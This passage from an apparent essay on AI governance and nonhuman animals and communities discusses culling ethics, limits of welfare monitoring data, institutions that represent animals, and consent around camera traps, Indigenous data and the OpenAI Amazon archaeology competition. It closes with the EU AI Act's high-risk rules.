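Someone who cares about animals as individuals would consider every cat, every marsupial and every common animal. Peter Singer's principle is that similar interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. On this view, the cull could be right if it prevented more suffering than it caused, but that isn't certain, because many of the 3,000 animals might otherwise starve or be eaten by owls. People who believe that each animal has a right to life may oppose the cull whatever the totals. Coghlan and Parker don't take a position on when such harm is justified, but they want people to count the death and suffering of targeted animals, the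 poisoning of misidentified ones and the distress of surviving companions.

On the individual view, the marsupials' rarity does not by itself add to the harm. Coghlan and Parker apply the word "harm" only to individuals and point out that what is bad for a species may not be bad for its members, or the reverse. Farmed chickens, for example, are in no danger of extinction, but billions of them live in poor conditions.

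People who value species and ecosystems as wholes would probably support the cull, because there are plenty of cats elsewhere but only 200 of the marsupials. In *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok defend a similar view. They think developers should base their moral decisions on the biosphere, meaning all the ecosystems that support life on Earth, rather than on humans alone. Developers would also consider the effects of making and running the devices, such as lithium mining and AI's energy use. But they don't rank one part of the biosphere above another, so their approach doesn't settle whether the agency should kill the cats.

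If only human interests create duties, the decision depends on what people would gain or lose. People might want the marsupials to survive for their grandchildren, value them as part of their culture, or pay to see them. They might also worry about poison near their pets. If nobody, now or in the future, cared about the marsupials or benefited from them, this view would give no reason to save them.

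The difference between the first two views would be clear if the cats ate only common house mice. Someone who values species as wholes would then have little reason to kill the cats, but someone who counts individual suffering would have nearly as much reason as before, since a mouse's pain matters just as much when mice are common.

The verdicts also depend on the predator. Stellinga and colleagues mention COTSbot, an underwater robot that finds and kills crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. They call the starfish invasive, though it is native to the reef and does the most damage when its numbers surge. A starfish has no brain and may well feel nothing, which removes much of the individual view's objection to killing it. The robot could then be acceptable under all three views, as long as it reliably avoids other animals and the killing helps the coral.

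The choice of representative could therefore decide the case before the discussion starts. A vet may focus on how the cats would die, and a conservation biologist on how soon the marsupials would go extinct. I think the agency should hear from both and ask each to state whether they speak for individual animals or for a species. Outsiders could then see what the disagreement is about, as they can when a reserve plan's weights are published.

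Coghlan and colleagues argue that respect for different opinions doesn't require organisations to stay silent when individuals with moral value face serious harm. They are replying to some people's view that organisations should stay neutral because the public disagrees so much about animals. Leaving the cats unrepresented wouldn't be neutral, because the agency would be acting on its own view of how much they matter. If their representative can argue but not veto, people who answer to the public still make the final choice.

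### What labels, counts and scores leave out

A representative will often know the animals mainly through data that other people chose to collect. Stellinga and colleagues argue that a dataset is never a neutral copy of an environment, because its makers must interpret the world in a form a computer can process.

A label can affect how people treat an animal. Coghlan and Parker give "food animal" as an example of a label that arguably contains a prejudice, since it describes an animal by what people do with it. The label "feral cat" may be accurate, but it leaves out whether the cat is nursing kittens, which would affect how much suffering its death causes.

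Animals are interchangeable in a count. Two reserves with 200 marsupials each look the same in a table, even if the animals in one are healthy and those in the other are starving. The number of species in an ecosystem can also stay the same while a common native plant disappears and a weed arrives.

A welfare score measures how the animals are doing, but an average score can hide those that need help most. Suppose a system scores each of the 10,000 hens in a shed from 0 to 10. If 9,900 hens score 8 and 100 score 1, the average is 7.93. In another shed, where every hen scores 7.9, the average is slightly lower, though no hen is badly off. The farmer could publish the lowest scores as well as the average, but even these would cover only what the sensors measure.

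People can still collect data, since a farmer who walks through a shed of 10,000 hens also gets a simplified picture and will miss many sick birds. But a representative needs access to some of the original video and to the animals themselves, and should be able to ask for measurements that the designers left out.

### The hard case of farmed animals

Farmed animals are difficult to represent because the person who collects the data usually also profits from the animals. They have a particularly strong claim to protection because people breed them and control almost everything about their lives. According to Coghlan and colleagues, this kind of dependence creates special duties.

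Automated monitoring uses cameras, microphones and other sensors to look for signs of illness such as coughing, lameness or loss of appetite. The system may alert the farmer, or it may change the feed or give medicine by itself. It can monitor large numbers of animals day and night, which no farmer could do. Sick animals benefit if the system finds them early and somebody treats them.

How often this happens is much less clear. Coghlan and Parker, drawing on a 2022 review of threats to welfare from such technology, say that its real-world accuracy and benefit to animals are "largely unestablished". Giersberg cites a pilot study of commercial health monitors for dogs. The study's title reports a very strong correlation only over longer periods. Such a monitor could measure a dog's activity over a month fairly accurately and still miss one bad night. The study wasn't about farm animals, but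 a farmer would have the same problem with a cow that becomes ill overnight.

A good validation study would test more than whether the system detects a sign. Imagine a herd with 100 lame cows:

| Stage | Cows remaining |
|---|---|
| Lame | 100 |
| Detected by the system | 80 |
| Treated by the farmer | 40 |
| Recovered after treatment | 28 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 80% recall, although only 28 of the cows were treated and recovered. If the farmer would have found and successfully treated 20 of the cows without the system, its benefit is eight more recoveries. Researchers could measure this benefit by giving the system to randomly chosen farms and comparing how the animals do on farms with and without it.

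A system that detects pain is harder to validate than one that identifies species. Researchers can test a bat classifier on recordings of known species, but they can't ask a cow whether she is in pain. They usually have to compare the system with human observers, who may miss the same signs. A better check would rely partly on the cows' own responses. Researchers would give a painkiller to half of the lame cows, chosen at random, and see whether their pain scores fell more than those of the rest.

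Even an accurate system could leave animals worse off overall. Coghlan and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead farms to use AI to confine animals more strictly and keep more of them. Suppose monitoring cuts the share of sick hens from 10% to 6%, and the farmer responds by doubling the flock from 10,000 to 20,000. The number of sick hens rises from 1,000 to 1,200, although the farm can correctly report that a larger share of its hens are healthy. At these rates, the number of sick hens rises whenever the flock grows by more than two-thirds.

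Coghlan and Parker also worry that monitoring could come to define what people mean by welfare. Cameras can measure weight and walking speed more easily than boredom or a lack of choice. If inspectors rely on scores based on these measurements, a farm could pass inspection because its animals are healthy, even if they live in bare, crowded sheds. Automation may also reduce the time farmers spend with their animals, and so their chances of noticing something the sensors miss.

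These concerns don't settle whether monitoring does more harm than good, and Coghlan and Parker report that the animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins thinks it is too soon to know. They are more pessimistic, mainly because the industry puts efficient production ahead of good lives for animals. But the same cameras could expose bad treatment if the footage reached someone outside the farm. A representative who could see the footage, compare it with the scores and find out whether the flock had grown would be well placed to judge whether monitoring was helping or harming the animals.

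### Committees, guardians and guidelines

Some institutions already speak for animals or ecosystems, though people didn't create most of them with AI in mind.

| Form of representation | What it can do | Power over data or models | Use in reviewing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal ethics committee | Approve, change or refuse research on animals | Can attach conditions to a project | Closest example is the Felixer trials |
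| Guardians of the Whanganui River | Speak for the river and take part in legal processes | No specific power | No apparent public record |
| Guidelines for animal-communication research | Advise researchers | None, unless an institution enforces them | No apparent public record |

Animal ethics committees have the most direct power. In Australia, a committee must include a vet, an experienced animal researcher, someone committed to animal welfare and an independent member of the public. It can refuse a project or require changes, so it could insist that a team measure a classifier's error rates before using it to control a trap. Ethics committees helped oversee the Felixer trials, some of which included a version with an AI camera. This was fairly close to reviewing an AI system, although the committees' main task was to review the research on animals.

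The committees' authority is narrow, however. They review research and teaching, so a farm that buys a monitoring system for ordinary production generally doesn't need their approval. A developer who trains a model on existing photographs may not need it either, because the project involves no new contact with animals. As the shark's case shows, a committee that approves a tag for research can't necessarily stop a government from later using the data to find and kill the animal.

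A 2017 New Zealand law recognises the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as a legal person. Two guardians act and speak for it, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. The law resulted from a settlement of Māori claims, so it also concerns Māori authority over the river and, arguably, over data about it.

This arrangement lets guardians act for a river without settling whether something without feelings can have interests, just as the law lets people act for a company. The law makes the guardians responsible for the river's health and well-being, so they don't need to work out what it wants. They could use this role to challenge a planning decision based on a poor model of water quality. But the law doesn't specifically entitle them to inspect the model or its training data, so they might have to argue for access through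 the planning process or the courts.

Guidelines for decoding animal communication deal with AI most directly. Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, and a programme at New York University have proposed a framework called PEPP ("prepare, engage, prevent, protect"). The field needs caution because, as Coghlan and colleagues point out, understanding whales, dolphins or bats better could help people protect them but could also make it easier to interfere in their lives. Researchers who play back a call they only partly understand might separate a mother from her calf. Hunters could also use a model designed to attract whales to research boats.

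Researchers can ignore such guidelines, and critics of AI ethics guidelines say that organisations use them to look responsible and delay regulation. Coghlan and colleagues think that guidelines may still have modest benefits, partly because animals get so little attention now. In animal communication research, a funder could make the guidelines much more effective by paying only for projects that follow them and by asking a whale biologist from outside the team to approve each playback experiment.

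*Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals* (Parker and Coghlan, 2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of creating institutions that permanently represent animals and their interests in AI governance. Its short outline doesn't specify who would appoint the representatives or what powers they would have. At a minimum, they would need to hear about a system before anyone uses it and be able to test it on new data, see what happens to the animals afterwards and ask a regulator to suspend it. They would also need funding from outside the company under review. A vet who works for an egg producer may understand its hens better than any outsider, but she would find it harder to recommend that her employer keep fewer of them.

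## Consent and authority when communities are in the data

A hen needs someone else to object for her, but a person who walks past a wildlife camera can object for herself. How far she gets depends on what kind of say she has. Suppose an agency wants to put 30 cameras in the forest around a village and use a classifier to sort the photographs. It could offer the villagers any of the following:

| What the villagers have | What the agency does | What happens if they say no |
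|---|---|---|
| Information | Explains what the cameras record, how the classifier works and how often it is wrong | The cameras go up anyway |
| Consultation | Asks for their views before deciding, and considers them | The agency may change its plan or go ahead |
| Consent | Asks them to agree to a particular use | The cameras don't go up |
| Authority | Accepts that they decide, both now and later | They can refuse, set conditions, or have the cameras and photographs removed |

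The agency could publish its code, calibrate its scores and send an ecologist to answer every question, and the villagers would understand the project but still have no power to stop it. They need the explanation, since people can't really agree to something they don't understand. But explaining the project doesn't oblige the agency to accept a refusal, or to ask again when it has a new use for the pictures.

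The international standard for projects that affect Indigenous peoples is *free, prior and informed consent*, a phrase used in the United Nations declaration on their rights. If an agency wants to count deer with cameras mounted on trees, villagers are hardly free to refuse when it also issues firewood permits and they fear losing theirs. Prior consent means that they agree before the agency installs the cameras. For their consent to be informed, the agency would have to tell them both that it wants to count deer and that it might send photographs of people to the police.

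### People in front of wildlife cameras

*Human Bycatch* (Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams, 2018) surveyed published camera-trap researchers about their most recent project. The 235 people who replied, about a quarter of those invited, described projects in 65 countries. Cameras had photographed at least one person in 90.1% of the projects, although 91.9% of respondents had not set out to photograph people. The share of such pictures was usually small, but half a percent of 100,000 images is 500 photographs of people.

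About a third of respondents (34.1%) had pictures of someone doing something that seemed private, such as performing a ritual or going to the toilet. Only 8.1% of projects had set out to photograph people, but 44.3% used images that appeared to show illegal activity. So even a villager who had agreed to a deer survey might not have agreed to pictures of people being used this way.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how much say local people had. Of the respondents, 59.2% had told local people about the project. Within that group, 37.0% (about 22% of all respondents) had involved them, for example in placing the cameras, and 12.3% (about 7% of all respondents) had asked their permission. It is unknown how many of that 7% would have accepted a refusal.

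Projects that had told local people about their cameras reported roughly as many objections, and as much interference with the cameras, as projects that had not. This is weak evidence that information has no effect, because researchers may be more likely to explain themselves where they already expect trouble. But it fits the reason respondents most often gave for the interference, which was fear of what someone might do with the images. Explaining how the cameras work doesn't remove that fear if local people don't trust whoever holds the images.

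These are researchers' answers, and the people in the photographs might describe the projects differently. Researchers had also written little about privacy. Sandbrook and colleagues searched the text of more than 1,200 camera-trap papers and found 83 that discussed theft of the cameras and two that discussed privacy.

### Women in the Corbett Tiger Reserve

*The Gendered Forest* (2024), by the social scientist Trishant Simlai and Chris Sandbrook, is the most detailed study from the perspective of the people being recorded. Simlai spent 14 months around the Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India and interviewed 270 local people.

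Women there go into the forest to collect firewood and grass, which they have a legal right to do. According to the University of Cambridge, many also go to escape violence or alcoholism at home. In the forest they can talk freely, smoke and sing, and the singing warns tigers and elephants that people are coming. Women told Simlai that they go quiet when they notice a camera, because they don't know who is watching or whether it records sound. Some walk deeper into the forest to avoid the cameras. Both responses make them more likely to surprise a dangerous animal. TRT World's *How wildlife monitoring tech is used to harass women in India?* reports that a tiger later killed one woman who had said that cameras were forcing her into unfamiliar places, though nobody can establish whether the cameras contributed to her death.

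*Negotiating The Gaze* (Simlai, 2019) describes a woman who began telling a friend that a man had hit her the night before. The friend hushed her because a camera was nearby.

Some of the harm was deliberate. In 2017 a camera photographed an autistic woman relieving herself, and local men with temporary jobs in the forest service spread the picture on social media. People from her village burnt the cameras. Down To Earth also reports that drones flew low over women from the Van Gujjars, a pastoralist community, and that the women dropped their firewood and ran.

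Interviews like these are good evidence that women fear the cameras and behave differently because of them, but they don't show how many women do, or how much the risk from tigers has risen. Simlai told Mongabay India (2025) that the press had sensationalised his findings, that he had never used the word "spy", and that he wanted rules for the cameras rather than a ban.

The reserve's director, Saket Badola, called the allegations "absurd" in The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*. He said the cameras were there to monitor wildlife, and staff used drones mainly for rescues and for tracking animals near villages. He also said villagers had made no such complaint since the first cameras went up in 2006, and promised to act on any evidence. A former director of the reserve, Rajiv Bhartari, doubted that anyone had installed cameras to watch people, but said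 that misuse of the images was always possible and that managers should welcome the research.

The lack of complaints counts for less because complaining is not safe. Simlai told Mongabay India that if a woman from a marginalised caste or tribe complained, officials would first ask what she was doing in the forest. According to The Free Press Journal's *Uttrakhand*, forest officials responded to the study partly by asking how women had entered restricted areas. The department also put Badola, who ran the reserve, in charge of the investigation, so the villagers would have to take their evidence to him.

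The state's wildlife chief accused Simlai of breaking a condition of his research permit by not sharing sensitive findings. Simlai replied that the permit was for a separate study of forest staff, and that he didn't need one to interview people in villages outside the reserve. The permit dispute has no bearing on whether the women's accounts are true.

### What deleting the pictures leaves

Many programs that find animals in camera-trap images can also find people, so a project could automatically delete or blur every picture of a person. Only 26.6% of respondents to the 2017 survey had any procedure for such pictures, and only 1.6% mentioned blurring or otherwise hiding people's identities.

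Automatic deletion could have kept the 2017 photograph off social media if the software had run before anyone looked at the memory card. According to Simlai, even the most junior forest staff in India can see camera-trap data, and many of them know the men in nearby villages. Deleting such photographs inside the camera would be safer than deleting them on an office computer, because a guard could copy the card on the way to the office.

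The software will also miss some people. If 2,000 photographs each show one person and it detects 98% of them, it will miss 40. People who are crouching or half hidden by grass are harder to detect than people walking upright along a path, so they will probably be overrepresented among the 40. A test on pictures of hikers could therefore overstate how well the software detects people in the most embarrassing photographs.

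Blurring people in camera images protects them less than deleting the images does, because neighbours in a small village may still recognise a woman by her shawl, her companions and the time she usually passes. But deletion would also destroy a picture of a guard hitting a villager, and nobody will know how often the cameras record people unless the software keeps a count of the images it deletes.

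None of this helps a woman who stops singing because she has seen a camera, since she can't tell by looking at it what the software does. A sign might reassure her if she trusts whoever wrote it. Asking the women which paths they use and putting the cameras elsewhere would probably help more. The reserve would have to let them influence where the cameras go, and better software can't give them that influence.

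### FAIR data and CARE

Communities also appear in data without being photographed, for example when elders tell researchers where turtles nest. Scientists who archive such information usually follow the FAIR principles, which aim to make data easier for both people and computers to use again:

- *Findable*: the dataset has a permanent identifier and a searchable description.
- *Accessible*: there is a standard way to obtain it, which may include a login.
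- *Interoperable*: it uses common formats and terms, so that others can combine it with their own data.
- *Reusable*: it comes with a clear licence and a record of where it came from.

The CARE principles start from the people whom the data concern. According to Regattieri (2025), in *Unpacking OpenAI’s Amazonian Archaeology Initiative*, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed them in 2019 to complement FAIR:

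- *Collective benefit*: the community should gain something from the use of its data.
- *Authority to control*: the community decides who may use the data and for what.
- *Responsibility*: those who use the data have to answer to the community for how they use it.
- *Ethics*: people's rights and well-being come first at every stage, including later reuse.

The two sets of principles conflict less than people sometimes suggest, because FAIR data don't have to be open. An archive could publish a description of the turtle map and let people apply to the community for the map itself. The Arafura Swamp Rangers' *Healthy Country Plan* (2025), from northern Australia, is a public document with similar controls. Its opening notice claims all the traditional and cultural knowledge in the plan as the intellectual property of the Indigenous people of the catchment, and requires written approval for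 any reproduction.

The main conflict is over large-scale reuse. A team that wants to train a global model on 500 datasets can download the open ones in an afternoon. If 60 of the others require a letter to a community council, the team may leave them out, and the model will probably work worse in those places, making it less useful to the communities that kept control of their data.

Sharing data too openly is harder to correct than restricting it too much, because a community can open its data later but can rarely close it again. Suppose 40 teams download the turtle map before the elders change their minds, and each team has a 90% chance of deleting its copy when asked. If the teams act independently, the chance that every copy disappears is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. This is a good reason to start with restricted access whenever people are unsure.

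### What a label can enforce after training

Traditional Knowledge Labels are one way for a community to keep its conditions attached to its data. The organisation Local Contexts provides a set of labels, which communities adapt in their own words. A community might use a label to identify itself as the source of a song, ask people to play the song only in a certain season, or restrict it to women. Archivists can also use the labels to record rules that copyright law has no category for.

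However, a label depends on people reading it and choosing to respect it. It is not a licence, and by itself it gives nobody a right to sue. Someone who opens a single recording in an archive will probably see the label, but a program that copies a million files may keep the audio and drop the text around it.

Recordings are harder to withdraw once a model has been trained on them. They help set the numbers inside the model, but nothing marks which numbers they affected. If a community withdraws 2,000 recordings, the developer can delete the files and keep using a model that learned from them. To remove their influence reliably, the developer has to train the model again without them. That might take a night for a small bird classifier, but for a very large model it could be too expensive to do for one community. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't recall their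 copies.

A community that wants to do more than request withdrawal therefore needs to agree on terms before training. A contract can require the developer to record which data went into which version, to retrain by a certain date if the community withdraws, and not to release the model publicly in the meantime. The community can also keep the recordings on its own computers and let developers bring their software to the data. Ammar and colleagues observe that local communities often keep little control over the data they supply. This is hard to fix with principles alone, because both arrangements need money and technical help.

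### Healthy Country AI in Kakadu

Kakadu National Park in northern Australia is a fairly encouraging example. Para grass, an introduced weed, had spread over floodplains where magpie geese used to nest. The Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal people with inherited rights and duties there, see the geese as an important sign of healthy Country, a word that covers the land and people's ties to it. Rangers, the national science agency CSIRO and Microsoft developed a system that uses drones and image recognition to monitor the geese and the grass.

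Traditional Owners helped to set the project's goals, which is more than consultation. Michael Douglas, who led the research programme behind the project, says in CIO's *CSIRO, Microsoft project combines AI with Indigenous knowledge to protect national parks* that the team first spent 18 months finding out what Traditional Owners considered most important. NESP's *Using Bininj Mungguy indicators to monitor the health of Country in Kakadu* (2021), the programme's final report, describes regular meetings at which Traditional Owners and district rangers guided the work at each site.

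Rangers fly the drones. According to CSIRO, one ranger, Kadeem May, guides a drone on a planned route 60 metres above the wetlands while it takes thousands of photographs. The rangers upload the photographs, and software finds the geese in them. It is less clear who labelled the pictures that trained the software. This may not matter much for geese, because most people would agree on what one looks like, but it matters more for the grass, where someone has to decide how thick a patch must be before it counts as a problem.

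The maps and counts appear on a dashboard that CSIRO built with the rangers and Microsoft. Traditional Owners, who have authority over the land, decided what to do about the grass. Territory Q reports that they looked at maps of the thickets and said work should not begin until late in the dry season, when people should burn the grass and then spray it.

Territory Q reports that the old hunting grounds are full of geese and ducks again. The project surveyed 30 hectares near Ubirr and 30 at Cannon Hill. Burning and spraying probably caused most of this recovery, and the rangers might have done both without image recognition. The drones gave the rangers quicker feedback on whether the treatment had worked, since checking on foot meant hours of walking in 40-degree heat. To measure the AI's benefit separately, researchers would need to compare treated areas with and without it.

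Much of this account comes from organisations that helped to run the project, so it may leave out disagreements. A community can also direct a project without controlling its data. The Traditional Owners' authority would be more secure if they could remove the images from the dashboard, move them to another company's software and continue the project if Microsoft left. Training helps them prepare to continue without Microsoft, and NAILSMA's *Healthy Country AI* describes plans to design a digital skills programme with Indigenous communities.

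### Māori speech at Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own language technology. It asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and used the recordings to train speech recognition. It wrote its own licence for the recordings instead of releasing them under an open one. The licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship, and requires others to get permission and to use the data in ways that benefit Māori.

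This comes close to the last row of the opening table, because the same organisation holds the recordings, trains the models and answers to local tribes. It can refuse to sell the data and still have a working tool. A community without its own engineers might have to choose between giving its recordings away and having no speech recognition.

Te Hiku Media controls only the recordings it holds. OpenAI trained its 2022 speech model, Whisper, on audio from across the web, including some in te reo Māori. Even if a community guards its archive, an outside company can train a model on its language using broadcasts and videos that other people put online. One broadcaster also cannot speak for everyone who uses the language, and some speakers may want their recordings used as widely as possible.

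### Searching the Amazon for archaeological sites

In May 2025, OpenAI launched the OpenAI to Z Challenge, a competition to find unrecorded archaeological sites in the Amazon, mainly in Brazil, using OpenAI's models and public data (OpenAI, 2025). The three prizes totaled $400,000. Entrants could combine satellite images, laser scans of the ground beneath the trees, colonial diaries and Indigenous oral maps.

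The rules set a high standard of transparency about methods. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* (2025), an optional guide for entrants, asked them to log every dataset and prompt so that a script could find the same five locations again to within 50 metres. Under the rubric, judges could award up to 20 points each for evidence, clarity, reproducibility, novelty and presentation, but none for consulting the people who live there. The guide mentioned "local partners" once, as part of a survey that entrants might propose after finding a site.

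The Brazilian archaeology society, SAB, objected within two weeks. In SAB's *Ofício n˚ 08/2025* (2025), it made several complaints:

- Brazil regulates archaeological research through a federal heritage agency, IPHAN, and nothing indicated that IPHAN knew about or had agreed to the fieldwork promised to the winners.
- OpenAI had not mentioned free, prior and informed consultation with local communities, which SAB considers necessary even for remote-sensing images of their territories.
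- The announced jury had no Amazon specialists and no community representatives.
- A live broadcast of "convincing" but unchecked finds could spread misinformation in a region already full of stories about lost cities.

SAB bases the duty to consult on Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which Brazil has joined. The convention mostly requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about official measures, with the aim of reaching agreement, so whether it applies to a private company's competition is open to dispute. Consultation alone would not have given communities a veto. The ethical complaint doesn't depend on the treaty. SAB points out that many of these communities already face threats to their land, and that data about their territories could do them irreversible harm.

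Regattieri adds that entrants had to waive all rights to their submissions, and that communities had no way to negotiate terms or share in the benefits. She also argues that the competition was really product testing, because interpreting sparse data under a forest canopy is useful practice for mining or logistics. OpenAI gained publicity and examples of its models at work, but Regattieri infers the product testing from the kinds of data involved and doesn't show what OpenAI did with the entries.

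Ravindranath (2025) reports in *Where should archaeologists dig next?* that Brazil's Indigenous ministry demanded a halt until OpenAI clarified its aims. OpenAI replied that it was following local laws and engaging with local institutions, and that all the data were already public. Sarah Parcak, an archaeologist and one of the judges, said that the datasets excluded areas known to contain uncontacted Indigenous groups. Having her and a second archaeologist on the panel partly answered the complaint about expertise, though one specialises in Egypt and the other in Mesoamerica.

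Banning the competition would not have stopped anyone from downloading the same public laser scans. But the competition's purpose was to produce information that was not yet public, namely the likely location of a site. A diary that mentions a village near a bend in a river reveals little until somebody matches it with a scan. Precise coordinates, like those of rare orchids, help looters as much as researchers. Data may also have become public without a community's consent. For example, a missionary may have written down an oral map a century ago without asking anyone.

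The winning team identified 67 patches of about a square mile each but had no plans yet to visit them, so nobody knows how many contain a site. *AI-ming backwards* (2025) gives a rough idea of what visits can reveal, based on 96 possible sites that archaeologists checked on the ground in Iraq. Eight of these came from an AI model that had given them very high scores, and four of the eight were real. Of the 88 that people had found in the images by ordinary methods, 77 were real. Eight is a tiny sample, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%, and the Amazon is a very different landscape. Still, the result shows that a high score cannot replace a visit, and visiting makes permission unavoidable.

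Defenders of such searches reasonably argue that deforestation and building destroy sites before anyone records them, and that officials can hardly protect a place they don't know about. Evidence of long settlement may also help Indigenous peoples. SAB itself credits archaeologists with documenting how long these peoples have lived in the Amazon and how much they have done to preserve it.

But these benefits don't require leaving residents out. Regattieri describes Amazônia Revelada, a project that does the same laser scanning in formal partnership with communities and with IPHAN's recognition. OpenAI could also have run a competition without exposing new places. With the agreement of the people concerned, it could have withheld the locations of some recorded sites and scored entrants on how many they found. That would also have measured how accurate their methods were, which the actual competition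 could not do.

### Whose categories?

Someone has to choose a classifier's categories before it can learn them. OpenAI invited competition entrants to find "hidden" sites and awarded points for novelty, but a place missing from every database can still be familiar to the family that fishes there. The word "site" also suggests a bounded place that belongs to the past. Regattieri argues that for Amazonian peoples, land, knowledge and community can't be separated in this way. A model might draw a box around an earthwork and leave out the path and the stretch of river that make it important to the people who use it.

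Species are easier to agree on, but counting them can still miss what matters to a community. NESP's *Keeping Country healthy in Kakadu National Park* (2020) describes how para grass kept geese from nesting and blocked the way to the places where the family of Simon Dempsey, a Traditional Owner and ranger, hunt turtles. A survey could show that the geese were back while the path was still overgrown.

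The word "resource" causes a similar problem in Corbett. *The Gendered Forest* criticises projects that treat women's collecting trips as economic transactions. The forest is also the one place where the women can talk and sing freely, and gas stoves would not replace that. A manager who thinks they come only for fuel might assume that giving them stoves would make the forest unnecessary.

Categories for people can do more direct harm. Sandbrook and colleagues describe a tiger survey in Sumatra that recorded "illegal human presence", a category that included both armed poachers and people collecting forest products. A classifier trained on that label would raise the same alarm for someone gathering fruit as for an armed poacher, which could be unjust even if the classifier had perfect precision.

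Nemorin and Bonami (2026), in *AI ethics through a decolonial lens*, argue that most AI ethics frameworks come from Western traditions and present their categories as universal. One of their examples is race, which fairness tests often treat as a fixed attribute of a person rather than a product of institutions and relationships. Their paper is exploratory, and they say it doesn't settle what should replace these frameworks.

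Shared categories are still useful, because nobody could tell whether a bird was declining across a continent if every village counted something different. Communities also often use outsiders' categories for their own ends. Simlai reports that the Van Gujjars now use satellite images, GPS and drones to map land they were evicted from, because Indian law lets them claim rights to it. A project can usually keep both kinds of information, with one field for the species and another for what the community says about the place. The second field should be optional, since filling it in would sometimes reveal what the community wants to keep private.

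Hausmann, Toivonen and Cortés-Capano (2026) warn in *A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability* that even this can become a token gesture if scientists decide which local knowledge counts as valid. A simple check is whether the second field has ever changed a decision.

### When a community disagrees

Saying that a community consented can hide disagreement within it. In Corbett, some men welcomed the cameras because they discouraged women from "straying" from household duties, and some asked to see the pictures of their wives. If the reserve had asked a council of these men for permission, it could have obtained prior, informed and enthusiastic consent to the cameras that harmed the women.

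Whether people are asked for permission may also depend on caste and land ownership. Simlai alleged to The Independent that drone teams ask the headman's permission in villages dominated by upper castes or large landowners, but ask no one before flying over entirely Dalit villages, whose residents are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Badola denies that staff misuse the drones.

A community's consent can be meaningful even when its members disagree, because countries also disagree internally and still make decisions that most people accept. But such disagreement does mean that different questions need different people to answer them. A village assembly can reasonably decide whether researchers may survey its forest, but it shouldn't be able to let them keep a photograph of a particular woman. Nor should she be able to give away a sacred story that belongs to the whole village.

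Where one group bears most of the risk, researchers can meet that group separately and ask what would make the project acceptable. Women who collect firewood, for example, might accept cameras on the ridge but not along the paths they use. If people still disagree, a short trial with the data kept in the village commits them to less than a permanent release. When the matter comes up again, those who lost the argument can point to what happened during the trial.

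Community control doesn't guarantee that everyone is heard either. Down To Earth's *From hunters to conservationists* describes how the village authority of Shirui, in north-east India, banned hunting for three years, with a few exceptions such as protecting crops. A resident later set up camera traps to document the results, and a former hunter showed him where animals were likely to pass. The villagers chose both the rule and the monitoring, which is much better than having a distant agency do it, but anyone who depended on hunting still had to follow the authority's decision.

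### When refusal blocks useful science

A community that refuses data collection can lose useful information. In Mavita, an Indigenous Miskitu community in Honduras, people blamed the endangered Baird's tapir for losses in their cassava fields. PetaPixel's *Camera Traps in Honduras Exonerate an Endangered Species Blamed for Eating Crops* (2026) describes how researchers monitored a field there for two months and found that the most frequent visitor was a rabbit. Without the cameras, people might have gone on blaming the tapirs. The evidence is a little weaker than the headline suggests, since tapirs visited too, and one tapir could eat more in a night than several rabbits. Still, residents had not known that rabbits came to the field at all.

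But Mavita is a poor example of why researchers should override a refusal, because the study dealt with a problem that the residents themselves had raised, and people have good reasons to agree to research like that. Ignoring people's wishes can also harm the research. Among Sandbrook and colleagues' respondents, 73.5% said that people had interfered with cameras in ways that damaged the project, and the damage was more common where the cameras photographed more people. One respondent found that somebody had lit a fire just to destroy a camera. A smaller survey that people accept may therefore produce better data than a larger one that they sabotage.

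People often refuse particular terms rather than the research itself. A community might refuse to have coordinates published but accept a map that shows only large grid squares, or allow a count of geese but not photographs of a burial ground. Researchers who treat the first "no" as final could miss these options, although asking repeatedly until people give in would make the consent less free.

If a frog species survives only on a community's land, the community's refusal could contribute to its extinction, even though people elsewhere also care about the species and the frogs have no say in the decision. Hausmann and colleagues argue that declining to use AI, restricting it or withdrawing it should count as legitimate outcomes. Few people would object to a community refusing a convenience, such as a faster way to count geese. A refusal that harms someone outside the community is harder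 to accept, and in that case the researchers should at least have to show that no less intrusive method would work.

If a community declines a survey, the refusal should be recorded in the data. Otherwise, a modeller may later see an empty square on the map and assume that no frogs live there. An entry such as "not surveyed, at the community's request" would prevent that mistake, provided the community agrees to the entry.

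## What the law requires

A village's refusal or a farmer's complaint may have no effect unless the law obliges the agency to respond. Laws about AI mostly protect people. Although laws that protect animals and habitats rarely mention AI, some can still keep a badly tested machine out of a forest.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has detailed rules on transparency and human oversight. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from *deployers*, who use it in their work. An agency that built its own wolf classifier would be both a provider and a deployer.

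The detailed rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two ways for a system to qualify:

- *As part of a product.* The system is a safety component of a product, or a product in its own right, under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I. That law must also require a third-party assessment of the product.
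- *Because of its use.* The system has one of the uses in Annex III. These fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

A provider can argue that a system with an Annex III use isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this argument and register the system. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

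### What Articles 13 and 14 demand

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy and the arrangements for oversight. If this applied to the wolf cameras, the agency would get much of what it needs, but the farmer would get nothing because the instructions go to deployers. For most kinds of Annex III system, Article 86 separately entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on the system significantly affects them.

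The instructions must also report, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The law has no equivalent rule for species, although the duty to disclose known limits on accuracy might cover seriously poor performance on a particular species.

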